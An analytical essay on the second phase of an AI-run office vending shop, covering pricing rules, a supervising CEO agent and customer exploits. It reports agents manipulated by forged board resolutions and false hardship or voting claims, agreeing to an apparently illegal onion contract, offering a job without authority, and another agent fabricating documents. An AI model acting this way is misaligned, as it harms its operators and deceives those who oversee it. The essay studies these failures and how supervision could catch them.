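Tungsten cubes caused the worst losses in phase one, but Clothius found a way to sell some types at a profit. Anthropic says this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes in-house. The likely reason is that the shop no longer had to pay an outside engraver. If the invented $115 cube needs $40 of engraving and customers will pay $150, the shop loses $5 on each one. If etching it in-house costs $5, the shop makes $30. Anthropic does not say whether the cubes' margins include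 any of the machine's cost, so the true profit may be smaller.

Part of the cubes' recovery therefore came from lower costs and may have had nothing to do with better resistance to customers. In the same December report, Anthropic joked that its expanding business still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times, and described this as "forcing Claudius to follow procedures". But a prompt is a request to the model, so Claudius could skip the check, or make it and then give way to a customer. The published description includes no mechanism that would stop the quote from going out in either case.

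Enforcing the rules in software would take the decision away from the model. The checkout could reject any price below the purchase cost already recorded in the inventory system, and the payment tool could create a link only after Claudius had saved a supplier's quote. The reworked shop did enforce limits on spending, through the missing payment interface and the balance check. Neither operator describes a minimum selling price enforced by software.

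The Journal test suggests that nothing in the checkout blocked prices below cost. On the old setup, with Sonnet 3.7, all the prices in the machine fell to zero after a staff member cited an invented company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging. The reworked version, with Sonnet 4.5 and a CEO agent, held out for a while, but reporters eventually persuaded it to make everything free again. Blocking such prices would have prevented both giveaways, however convincing the reporters' arguments were. The newsroom's setup may have differed in some details from Anthropic's, but Anthropic presented it as a test of the same two phases.

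The operators had reasons not to restrict Claudius completely. Andon Labs wants to learn how far an agent can run a business on its own, and it would learn little about the model from a shop whose software made all the important decisions. When the interviewer from The Cognitive Revolution proposed breaking the work into small, tightly controlled tasks, Backlund agreed that this would help a lot but thought the real world was too messy for it to be enough. Anthropic also warned against guardrails so restrictive that they limit what a model could earn.

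A minimum price would be a fairly mild restriction, since Claudius could still choose products, compare suppliers and charge as much as it liked. The rule would need exceptions, such as for food about to expire, and it would fail whenever somebody entered the wrong cost. It also would not cover refunds or store credit, so a customer who could no longer get a cube for $80 might pay $230 and then ask for the money back.

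## The supervising CEO agent

The operators relied on a second agent to hold Claudius to the rules they did not enforce in software. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius "wasn't really prioritizing financials", so Andon Labs set up the second agent to keep track of it. They prompted the new agent to be "super capitalistic" and always put profit first. It became the shop's CEO and was named Seymour Cash after a disputed staff vote.

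Anthropic wanted the CEO agent to give Claudius concrete business goals, put some pressure on it to meet them, and end the indiscriminate discounts and free items of phase one.

### Targets and rules

Seymour had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a common management method that pairs each goal with numbers for judging whether it has been met. Anthropic gives the examples of selling 100 items in a week and making no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report to Seymour in a Slack channel that Anthropic created for the two agents, where they also discussed strategy. In Anthropic's film, transcribed by Learning Library, an employee says that Claudius was responsible for talking with staff and Seymour for the long-term health of the business.

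In a message published by Anthropic, Seymour congratulates Claudius on $408.75 of revenue that day, 208% of the target, which implies a daily target of about $197. Seymour sets a third-quarter revenue target of $15,000 and reports a current total of $2,649.20 (17.7%) and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. Under "Key Rules", Seymour writes: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin."

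Seymour calculated the gap incorrectly. $15,000 minus $2,649.20 is $12,350.80, so Seymour's figure is $63.55 too small. A spreadsheet would have avoided this error. The error had little effect, but monitoring these numbers was Seymour's job.

Revenue is also an odd main target for an agent that is supposed to put profit first, because the shop could meet it by taking in $15,000 for goods that had cost $16,000. A target of 100 items a week has the same flaw, since the quickest way to sell more items is to cut their prices. Only the margin rule and the goal of no loss-making sales protected profit.

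The 50% margin rule meant charging at least twice the cost, so a snack that cost the shop $2.40 would have to sell for at least $4.80. If staff also kept their standing 25% discount, the list price would have to be at least $6.40 to preserve the margin. Few people will pay such prices when there is a fridge of free drinks nearby, so a rule this strict was bound to lead to requests for exceptions.

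The shop didn't always keep to it. The Decoder, describing Anthropic's chart of the best-selling products, reports that the shop's own branded hats sold at a 50% loss. If that figure is a margin, a hat that cost the shop $15 would have sold for $10. Clothius handled the merchandise, but The Decoder places Seymour above both Clothius and Claudius. Seymour may have approved the price or never seen it.

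The approval rule had a similar weakness. It required Claudius to pass a customer's request to Seymour and wait for a decision before answering, but Anthropic describes no mechanism that made Claudius wait.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic pointed out that a refund or credit gives up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount may give up only part of it.

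Whether customers got less out of the shop overall therefore depends on how much each kind of concession was worth before. Let D, G, R and C be the earlier dollar values of discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits, and assume that the average value of each kind stayed the same. The total was D + G + R + C before and 0.2D + 0.5G + 3R + 2C afterwards. It falls only if

0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C.

The left side is what the shop saves on discounts and free items, and the right side is what it pays out in additional refunds and credits. The two can easily cancel out, as in this invented example:

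| Concession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $5 | 50 ($250) | 10 ($50) |
| Free items worth $20 | 10 ($200) | 5 ($100) |
| Refunds of $20 | 5 ($100) | 15 ($300) |
| Store credits of $20 | 5 ($100) | 10 ($200) |
| Total | 70 ($650) | 40 ($650) |

The shop makes 43% fewer concessions but gives up as much money as before, because one extra $20 refund offsets the savings from four avoided $5 discounts. If refunds and credits had initially totaled $50 each, the overall amount would have fallen from $550 to $400. If refunds had initially totaled $150 and credits $100, it would have risen from $700 to $800.

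Anthropic has not published the real base figures. The stories from phase one are mostly about discount codes and free cubes, which suggests that refunds and credits were small at first and that the total fell. But a free tungsten cube makes a better story than a refund, so the stories may not be representative. The assumption about average values could also be wrong. If Seymour blocked small discounts and allowed large ones, discounts fell by less than 80% in dollars.

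Customers may also have been owed some of the refunds, for example when an order never arrived. The new payment links could have increased the number of legitimate refunds, because cancelling a prepaid order means returning money.

The business was also expanding, and Anthropic does not say whether its counts adjust for the number of sales. If sales had doubled, refunds per sale would have risen by only half, and discounts per sale would have fallen by 90%. Still, Anthropic wrote that the refunds and credits came "in the place of discounts", so it evidently did not regard them all as ordinary customer service.

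The margin rule may help to explain the shift. If a cube cost the shop $115, the rule would require Claudius to charge at least $230. At that minimum price, even a 10% discount would break the rule. A full refund wouldn't, because the listed price stays at $230, but the shop would lose $115 if the customer kept the cube. Seymour had to approve refunds as financial decisions, but the published message set no numerical limit on them. There is no evidence that either agent exploited this gap on purpose, and an agent trying to satisfy both the customer and a pricing rule could end up giving refunds without planning to exploit it.

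The same message told Claudius to monitor tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery", a business term for putting things right with a dissatisfied customer, often by compensating them. So the agent that was supposed to protect the margin was also asking for unhappy customers to get urgent attention.

### One refusal in nine

Seymour denied over 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%.

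A high approval rate could be consistent with good management if Claudius had sent Seymour only deserving cases, but the operators had appointed a manager because Claudius judged such cases poorly. The rate also leaves out any requests that Claudius refused on its own because approving them would have meant asking Seymour. Those refusals would be a real benefit of having a CEO.

Seymour blocked one request in nine, so its refusals alone could have cut discounts by 80% only if it refused about four discounts in five and approved nearly everything else. This is possible, since Anthropic did not break the requests down by type. More likely, Claudius was proposing fewer discounts, whether because of its new instructions, because customers asked less often, or because it now had a boss.

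### How Claudius persuaded its boss

Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour started out as a tough CEO who tracked the margins. Claudius would then reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. They would go back and forth until they largely agreed on whatever they were discussing.

Managers in ordinary companies also sometimes give in when sales staff plead for their customers, but Seymour had little to go on besides Claudius's account. A customer only had to persuade Claudius, and could spend an afternoon doing so. Claudius would then present the case to Seymour. Seymour might have been suspicious of a hardship story from a stranger who wanted a free cube, but it heard the story from a colleague that already believed it.

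Petersson hypothesized that both agents remained helpful assistants "deep down", however hard Andon Labs prompted the CEO to care about profit. If so, the CEO had much the same weakness as the agent it supervised, and the prompt only hid it for a while. The operators have not published a comparison with a CEO built on a different model.

### Two copies of one model

Anthropic wrote that Seymour shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which made sense because they ran on the same model. In the film, an employee says that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was perhaps "just too similar". For example, both agents were ready to go ahead with an onion contract that US law forbids.

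*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) has since measured how often copies of one model make the same mistake. The models tested included Sonnet 4.5, one of the two that ran the shop in phase two. They read a transcript of the first two rounds of a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players help each other with hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions about what a hint meant, and the models tried to work out which.

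When the transcript contained some evidence about a player, a single copy of Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 19.5% of the time. Three copies were all wrong about the same player in 11.7% of cases, compared with the 0.7% (0.195 cubed) expected if their mistakes had been independent.

When one copy was wrong, the other two were both wrong about 60% of the time (11.7% divided by 19.5%), so a second copy checking the first would have missed at least 60% of its mistakes. An equally accurate checker whose mistakes were independent would have missed only about 20%.

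A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are harder for another copy to catch. Opus 5.5 misread only about 11% of these players. But when one copy misread a player, the other three did too 78% of the time, and three copies were worth only about 1.1 independent observers. At its maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and both results barely changed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across different models: the more accurate two models are, the more they tend to agree when both are wrong.

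Giving Seymour a different model might have helped somewhat. In the Hanabi test, teams of three different Claude models misread a player together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams' members were individually less accurate. Replacing one Claude model with a small OpenAI model gave the same 7.5%. Much of the problem was that some players were hard for every model to read, and changing the model can't fix that.

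The test in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to a supervisor's job. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had models look for them. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

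This supports using a second model, but not conclusively. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so a reviewer's capability may matter as much as whether it is a different model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model. Song also worked alone and could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

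None of these tests involved a customer asking for a refund. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a late delivery deserves one, whereas a Hanabi player either follows a convention or doesn't. If Claudius gave in because it was trained to please people, a copy would probably share that tendency at least as fully as it shares a misreading, but the tests don't measure this.

### Talking until they agree

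Seymour and Claudius spent hours talking to each other, which likely made Seymour less useful as a second opinion. There is evidence from other settings that long discussions between agents lead them to agree without making them more accurate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that nobody can simply look up, a task a bit like guessing what a tungsten cube costs. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but hardly changed the error they shared. Agents that reconsidered their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated.

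If the same holds for larger models, the fact that Seymour and Claudius eventually agreed on a refund is very weak evidence that the refund was a good idea. It may not hold, because the largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. The agents in the study also exchanged estimates, whereas Claudius could tell Seymour something new about a customer. In principle, that should make a discussion more useful, provided the information is true.

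An agent can also lose track of its role during a conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, with one agent buying and the other selling. Sometimes an agent, usually the buyer, began to talk and act like the other side. In one example, a customer's agent proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal, and typically after seven or more turns. Sonnet 4, which ran the shop at the start of phase two, had moderate rates.

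Seymour's move from protecting the profit margin to granting exceptions looks similar. The researchers tried the same remedy as Andon Labs, a stronger prompt, which told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Such prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. About 93% of all negotiations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers found the role changes among these apparently successful negotiations, so counting completed deals would not have revealed them.

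The comparison is inexact because a buyer and a seller are supposed to want different things, whereas Seymour and Claudius worked for the same shop and should often have agreed. Seymour could also grant a discount while still acting as CEO, as managers routinely do.

Having the agents give structured responses worked best in the negotiation study, cutting the rate to 9%. For the shop, this suggests having Claudius submit a form with the item's cost, its price, the amount requested and the evidence for the customer's claim. A fresh copy of Seymour could then decide each case without seeing the preceding conversation. Neither operator reports having tried this. The form would leave less room for pleading, but it wouldn't prevent false claims, and Seymour would still share Claudius's blind spots.

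The agents' conversations strayed furthest from business at night, and the operators sometimes woke to find the two had been chatting for hours. In one message, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and described a rise from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes, although the real shops were in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius called the announcement the absolute pinnacle of achievement and said that 27 notes documented the journey.

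The agents sent other messages like these. Petersson recalled that Andon Labs once grouped the agents' messages by meaning, and that a language model labelled one whole group as religious, existential and concerned with transcendence. Anthropic compared the exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had described in its system card for Claude 4. One of the podcast's hosts remembered the card describing two Claudes that began speaking in emojis when left to talk to each other for long enough.

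Petersson's explanation was that after a few hours of this, the agents' context consists mostly of their own messages. Each enthusiastic message then prompts another, and neither agent brings the conversation back to running the shop. This seems a reasonable account of the overnight conversations, but a shared willingness to please better explains the discounts. Claudius could plead a customer's case and Seymour could grant an exception in two messages, long before either agent's context had filled up.

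The night-time messages cost the operators money in tokens, but Anthropic did not link them to any particular concession. Firmer prompts eventually stopped the messages, though Anthropic did not report whether Seymour also approved fewer requests after that.

### A different job for Seymour

Anthropic concluded that pressure from the CEO "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance", and that the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour. It took this as a reason to have a better-calibrated CEO, not to do without one. The film gives a more favourable account, in which the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their underlying architecture changed, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

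The published figures are better evidence that Seymour was a weak check on Claudius than that it did harm. Claudius would probably have granted most of the 800 or so approved requests without a CEO, so Seymour's approval often made no difference. Seymour made things worse only when its involvement led to a concession Claudius would not otherwise have made, or turned a small discount into a full refund. The rise in refunds suggests that this sometimes happened, but Anthropic's figures don't show how often, or whether the resulting losses outweighed the savings on discounts and free items.

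By 2026, Seymour's job had changed. Backlund told Latent Space that with the latest Sonnet, the agents had divided the work quite nicely. Seymour handled new projects, such as a proposal to sell a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests.

This resembles the separation of roles that had worked with Clothius. The smoother cooperation Backlund described is therefore weak evidence of whether a newer model would supervise more strictly, because Seymour was no longer mainly supervising. Seymour's authority remained shaky where the two agents' work still overlapped. When Claudius completed the Amazon order that Seymour had told it to leave alone, Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders and said they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

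Andon Labs also uses a lead agent in its newer businesses. According to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026), a summary of Petersson's interview with Fortune, each business has a "mechanical CEO" above separate agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. It is unclear from the summary whether this CEO decides on discounts and refunds. Backlund said that Andon Labs had explored such arrangements too little and that he still planned to find out which ones suit current models.

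## Customer exploits that survived the changes

The operators wanted Seymour to catch Claudius's misjudgments, but they had defined that job mostly in terms of money. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of haggling, and instead of asking for discounts they proposed a contract, reported a theft and cast votes. Anthropic wrote that Claudius had become much better at its job but that several of these exchanges revealed "concerning levels of naïveté". Each time, a person had to correct the problem because none of the new tools or rules did.

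### A bet on the price of onions

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Seymour objected, and Seymour praised the idea and drafted the terms. Seymour set the price for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one wholesaler's bulk price range of $0.50 to $0.80.

Under these terms, the shop would never handle an onion. The engineer would buy them directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference in cash. If the price had risen above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. At a January price of P dollars a pound, the shop's gain or loss would be

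400 × (0.65 − P).

If the price reached $0.80 a pound, the engineer would pay $320 for the onions and the shop would owe 400 × $0.15, or $60, bringing the engineer's net cost back to the agreed $260. At $1.30 a pound, the shop would owe $260. The shop could gain at most $260, and only if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit.

A farmer with 400 pounds of onions to sell could sensibly accept such terms, because if the price rose, the farmer would earn more on the onions and could make the payment out of that. The shop had no onions, so it would have been betting that the price wouldn't rise. Seymour's terms included no fee for taking on this risk.

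The terms also didn't specify whose price would count. If it was the price the engineer paid, the engineer could buy at the top of the existing range, $0.80, and collect $60 even if market prices hadn't changed. Seymour planned to get exact quotes from two suppliers, but that would not have settled whose price counted.

Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that, according to Anthropic, bans contracts of this kind. Seymour apologised for "the initial overreach" and cancelled the plan. Lawyers might dispute whether the law covers a private deal made on Slack, but neither agent had raised the question. Seymour had already suggested using the same approach to source other goods.

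The phase-two safeguards were poorly suited to this request. The price check made no difference because Seymour did look up the price of onions. The 50% margin rule needs a cost and a selling price, but the shop wasn't selling anything. People approved the shop's purchases, but it wasn't buying anything. The only rule that clearly applied required the CEO to approve all financial decisions, and the CEO had written this contract.

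Petersson had described this kind of failure to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. He said that a model will know whether something is illegal if you ask it directly, but won't realise it's illegal if you trick it into doing it. Nobody had asked Claudius or Seymour whether the onion contract was legal. If Petersson is right, the operators could have added that question to the checks Claudius already made before answering a request for a new product.

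An agent can also ask itself whether an action is allowed and then rationalize taking it. In a post introducing its safety report, Andon Labs (2025) quotes the private reasoning of an agent it had caught lying about fire-hazard documents. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss, considered whether the rules let it fabricate data, then noted that they didn't prohibit "generating data".

Seymour's quick retreat is also weak evidence that it knew the law. It might have backed down just as quickly if the employee had made up the Onion Futures Act. In the newsroom trial, an invented company rule made the phase-one Claudius stop charging.

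### A security guard for the fridge

A member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that several people had been taking items from its fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items they had taken so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were and had no way to trace them. It then asked that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

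Claudius offered $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down, adding that the job "would need CEO approval anyway".

Claudius therefore seems to have known the approval rule but mentioned it only after somebody objected. If it had applied the rule from the start, it would have asked Seymour before discussing pay. That might not have helped much, since Seymour approved most of Claudius's requests and had missed the legal problem with the onions. Anthropic does not report that Seymour took part in this conversation.

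The job made little business sense even apart from the law. If a snack costs the shop $2.40, a guard paid $10 an hour would have to prevent the theft of more than four snacks an hour to cover the wage. An eight-hour shift would cost $80, about two-fifths of the daily revenue target that Seymour's message implied. The price check did not help because it applied to products, and Claudius was trying to hire someone.

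The employee may have been telling the truth. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had stolen anything, and Claudius didn't try to find out before it started recruiting. It could have asked Andon Labs to count the items in the fridge and compared the count with its inventory records. This would have shown how much was missing, but not who had taken it. A host of the Latent Space podcast remembered a security camera at the shop, meant to make sure people paid, but neither operator says whether it covered this fridge.

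### Votes from 164,000 Apple employees

Before introducing the CEO agent, the operators asked Claudius to hold a staff vote on the agent's name. Petersson told Latent Space that one man suggested "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that he was in touch with Tim Cook, who ran Apple. The man claimed Cook had agreed that every Apple employee was voting for this name. Claudius gave the name 164,000 votes and called the event revolutionary for democracy.

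Petersson had told a similar story to The Cognitive Revolution the year before. Backlund added that the trick had taken only about two messages, fewer than it usually took to fool Claude. He said another customer got a free bag of chips in about as few messages by claiming to be poor and to have lost their food stamps. Claudius had mostly seen through cruder stories, such as one about a kidnapped grandmother who would die unless it helped.

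Anthropic describes another part of the election and doesn't mention the Apple votes. Mihir, a staff member, suggested the name "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual CEO of the business. The project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

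In Petersson's version, the man who became CEO did the persuading himself. He told Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO, not what the CEO should be called, and that he was the best choice. His friends then voted for him, and he resigned the next day.

The voting thread ran to hundreds of messages, so both accounts could be partly right. For example, the man could have resigned after the overseers stepped in. But in Anthropic's account, Claudius appears to have confused the vote on a name with the choice of a chief executive by itself, which could have happened even if all the voters were honest, while in Petersson's account somebody talked it into the confusion. Petersson was speaking from memory and could not recall how the name Seymour Cash had come about, so Anthropic's written account is probably more reliable about who said what. The Apple story is still credible, since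 Petersson had told it within months of the event.

The operators' accounts suggest that Seymour was not yet supervising Claudius at the time of the vote, although The Decoder reports that Claudius took control away from Seymour. Petersson said they held the vote because the new agent did not have a name yet, and Anthropic says the overseers had already lined Seymour up for the job. The vote therefore tested only Claudius and can't count as a failure of Seymour's supervision. Anthropic does not date the vote, so Claudius may also have lacked some of the later tools then.

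None of the changes that Anthropic lists was designed to check a claim about other people's votes. Claudius could have counted one vote for each Slack account in the thread and ignored votes reported on behalf of others. It also had a tool for creating and reading Google forms, though perhaps only later. A form that accepted one response per staff account would have recorded the man's own vote and none from Apple. Such a count would still rely on the accounts being genuine, which the copied Slack profile behind the $5 MacBooks was not.

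Claudius also had no power to choose its own boss. Its announcement changed who it thought was in charge, but the operators still controlled the software and could install Seymour anyway. Neither account records whether the human CEO used his day in the job to get anything from the shop.

Some of this credulity may be particular to Claude. Andon Labs also ran a machine at xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Petersson thought Grok was harder to trick, though he had no measurements to support this.

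### Gold bars and a sign-off

Some employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price. If a bar sold for $1,000 everywhere else and Claudius charged $900, for example, a customer could resell it immediately, make $100 and come back for another. Employees who bought discounted tungsten cubes to keep would eventually have enough of them, but those reselling gold would have no reason to stop until the shop ran out of money.

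The phase-two safeguards were much better suited to the gold request than to the onion contract. Claudius could look up the public price of gold, and a person had to approve purchases. The 50% margin rule would have required Claudius to charge $2,000 for the hypothetical bar, which no customer would pay. Anthropic says that staff attempted these purchases, but not whether any succeeded or what stopped them.

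Other employees convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This cost nothing, and a helpful agent has little reason to refuse, but it let one customer change how Claudius wrote to everybody else. Normally only a shop's owner can set a standing rule like that. If Claudius doesn't distinguish between owners and customers, somebody could try the same approach with a more expensive rule, such as a permanent discount for their team. Anthropic does not report that anyone managed this in phase two.

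### A forged board resolution

Anthropic arranged the Wall Street Journal trial to test Claudius in an adversarial environment it didn't control. In its December report, the company acknowledged that the reporters had found "creative ways" to get free items, and did not dispute the newspaper's findings.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 within three weeks. Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes" and ordered the fish. Futurism reports that the team running the experiment ended it after those three weeks. Neither article separates losses under the old setup from losses under the reworked one, so the total is weak evidence about phase two.

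One trick does belong to phase two, because it worked on both Claudius and Seymour, the CEO. Reporters staged a fake board resolution, which both agents accepted "without question", according to The Decoder. Globes says the reworked shop held out for a while, so the agents may have resisted earlier attempts before giving in to the resolution. The reporters eventually got everything free, and Seymour at best delayed this.

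A customer who pleads for a discount is asking Seymour for an exception to a rule, whereas a forged board resolution appears to change the rule itself. Because a board outranks a CEO, even an agent that cares a great deal about profit might think it has to obey. Prompting Seymour more firmly to put profit first would not help it determine whether the board was real. For that, it would need a source that customers can't write to, such as a list of directors in its system prompt or a separate channel for the owners' instructions. Neither operator describes such a source.

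Another possible reason Claudius failed to follow its own rules, according to The Decoder, is that very long chat histories had overloaded its context window. This could explain why it forgot a rule about prices. But even with an empty context window, an agent would have had no way to verify the resolution, and the Apple votes took only about two messages.

### What the safeguards covered

The phase-two changes may have protected the shop's prices but not its agents' judgement about who was speaking, what was legal and what they were allowed to decide. The gold bars fit this well, since they were the only request in this section that depended on a product's price, and Anthropic reports no successful purchase.

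The newsroom trial contradicts the first part of that conclusion. The reporters got free goods from the reworked shop without having to deceive it about what anything cost, and increased refunds and store credits cost the shop money without changing its list prices. The changes therefore protected Claudius only from quoting bad prices out of ignorance.

The second part has more support, although the evidence is a few stories that Anthropic selected from many. Tricks that Claudius simply refused would have made dull stories, so the selection probably makes the agents look more gullible than they were. But some successful tricks may have gone unnoticed. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs skimmed the logs, occasionally had models search them, and was probably missing some things.

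The agents' use of Slack made mistakes easier to spot, because colleagues could read the onion contract and the job offer and object to them. If the engineer had negotiated in private, the contract might have remained in place until January.

Reviewing emails would not have been a good substitute, because Claudius and Seymour made their promises to staff on Slack. When The Cognitive Revolution asked Backlund where he would first put a human reviewer, he chose outgoing emails, which makes sense for a shop that orders its stock by email.

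Andon Labs had also begun experimenting with having a trusted model edit another model's replies before they were sent, and with blocking some replies. Petersson compared this to the work of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. He did not say whether Anthropic's shop used these methods, and Anthropic says it added no sophisticated new guardrails in phase two.

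Such a reviewer might well have caught the onion contract, since a model that knows the law only needs to be asked whether the contract is legal. It would have had more trouble with the board resolution because, like the first model, it would have had no access to the real board. A minimum price enforced by the checkout would work better in that case.

The table sets each case against the safeguard that came closest to covering it.

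| Case | How far it got | Closest safeguard | Why it did or didn't help | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion contract | Both agents were ready to go ahead | CEO approval | Seymour had drafted the terms | A staff member |
| Demanding payment from thieves | Claudius asked what they had taken | Inventory records | Could show missing stock, but not who took it | Not reported; Claudius had nobody to bill |
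| Security job at $10 an hour | Claudius made an offer | CEO approval | Claudius cited the rule only after an objection | A staff member |
| Votes on behalf of other people | Claudius accepted them | None | No tool checked who had voted | Not reported |
| Human declared CEO | Claudius announced it | Operators' control of the software | Worked, but only after the announcement | The overseers, or the man himself by resigning |
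| Gold bars below market price | Attempts only | Price check and human approval of purchases | May have worked; Anthropic does not say | Not reported |
| Fixed emoji or sign-off | Claudius adopted it | None | No published rule on who could set standing instructions | Not reported |
| Forged board resolution in the newsroom | Both agents accepted it | Supervision by the CEO | Seymour believed it too | Nobody, as far as the accounts show |

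## Which changes can be credited with the improvement

Claudius still accepted a forged board resolution as real in late 2025, but Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as phase two went on. That result combines data from the machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Anthropic published two charts of the recovery, one of business performance and one of profits. The labels on the first include the arrival of the CRM system, which was a countermeasure, and three signs of growth: the second San Francisco machine and the openings in New York and London. In the caption, Anthropic writes only that changes to the setup "seem to have stabilized and, eventually, improved" the business. Even a sharp rise right after the CRM label wouldn't show that the CRM caused it, because Anthropic was revising the rest of the setup in the same months.

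A count of losing weeks also leaves out how much the shop lost in them. A shop that makes $50 a week for ten weeks and loses $600 in the eleventh has only one losing week but is down $100 overall. The chart probably leaves out the toughest customers too. The locations Anthropic names are its own offices, so the chart doesn't seem to include the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where losses passed $1,000.

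### How a losing week turns profitable

Suppose the goods that leave the shop in a week have a total list price of L. Let m be the margin the shop would earn if everyone paid that price, and c the share of L that it gives up in concessions. The goods cost (1 − m) × L and bring in (1 − c) × L, so the week's profit is

(m − c) × L.

A week loses money when c is larger than m. Claudius lowers c by resisting customers, but raising m can also make a losing week profitable, even if Claudius is just as easy to persuade.

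A shift in the product mix could have raised profits even if Claudius conceded just as much to customers. Suppose snacks have a 5% margin and custom merchandise 40%, and Claudius gives up $100 on every $1,000 of goods. If merchandise makes up a tenth of the goods, the average margin before concessions is 8.5% and the shop loses $15. If it makes up half, the margin is 22.5% and the shop earns $125. These numbers are invented, but merchandise did become one of the most common kinds of request, and much of it sold at a decent profit.

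New offices could have had a similar effect through c. If San Francisco sold $800 of goods a week at a 10% margin and gave up $100, it would lose $20. If New York and London then added another $800 of weekly sales at the same margin, and nobody there haggled, the combined shop would earn $60 a week while San Francisco still lost $20. Anthropic's report doesn't compare the offices, so staff in the new ones may have haggled just as hard.

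People also stepped in when the shop got into trouble. Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of awkward situations with customers. A colleague's objection ended the onion contract before it could cost anything. The profit figures therefore include the effect of human help, and they overstate Claudius's own performance to the extent that people intervened.

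Anthropic's overall assessment suggests that m improved more than Claudius's resistance did. It found Claudius much better at "good-faith business interactions", meaning finding items, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales. But Claudius was still as eager to please as in phase one, which made it "a mark" for adversarial testers. Discounts fell after Seymour arrived, which is evidence that at least one part of c fell as well, but refunds and store credits rose, which increased other parts of c.

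Petersson told Latent Space that it is "very wasteful" to report only the final number from a long simulated run and throw away everything that led up to it. The same problem applies to the office shop, where a profitable week could mean either that Claudius refused forty requests for free chips or that it received none.

### Tired testers

Anthropic noticed that its staff's efforts to trip up Claudius had slowed. They had been trying for many months, and an AI-run shop in the office had begun to seem normal. This was partly why the company took Claudius to the newsroom, where such a shop was still new.

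Much of the drop in discounts could be due to customers tiring of asking for them. If requests halved around the time of Seymour's arrival, an 80% fall in discounts means that the share of requests Claudius granted fell to 40% of its earlier level, so it did become firmer. If requests also fell by 80%, Claudius was no firmer than before.

The rise in refunds counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since people who had merely lost interest should have asked for fewer refunds too. But Anthropic said that its staff had moved on to other tricks. If customers gave up on discount codes and started complaining about their orders instead, discounts would have fallen and refunds would have risen even without the CEO.

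Fewer requests may also have made Claudius better at handling the ones that remained. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson said that such agents are really good with a single task but get overwhelmed "as soon as you ask a hundred things in parallel". He also recalled that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". Testers could have become bored because Claudius was harder to exploit, but their boredom could also have led them to test it less, making it look more resistant than it was.

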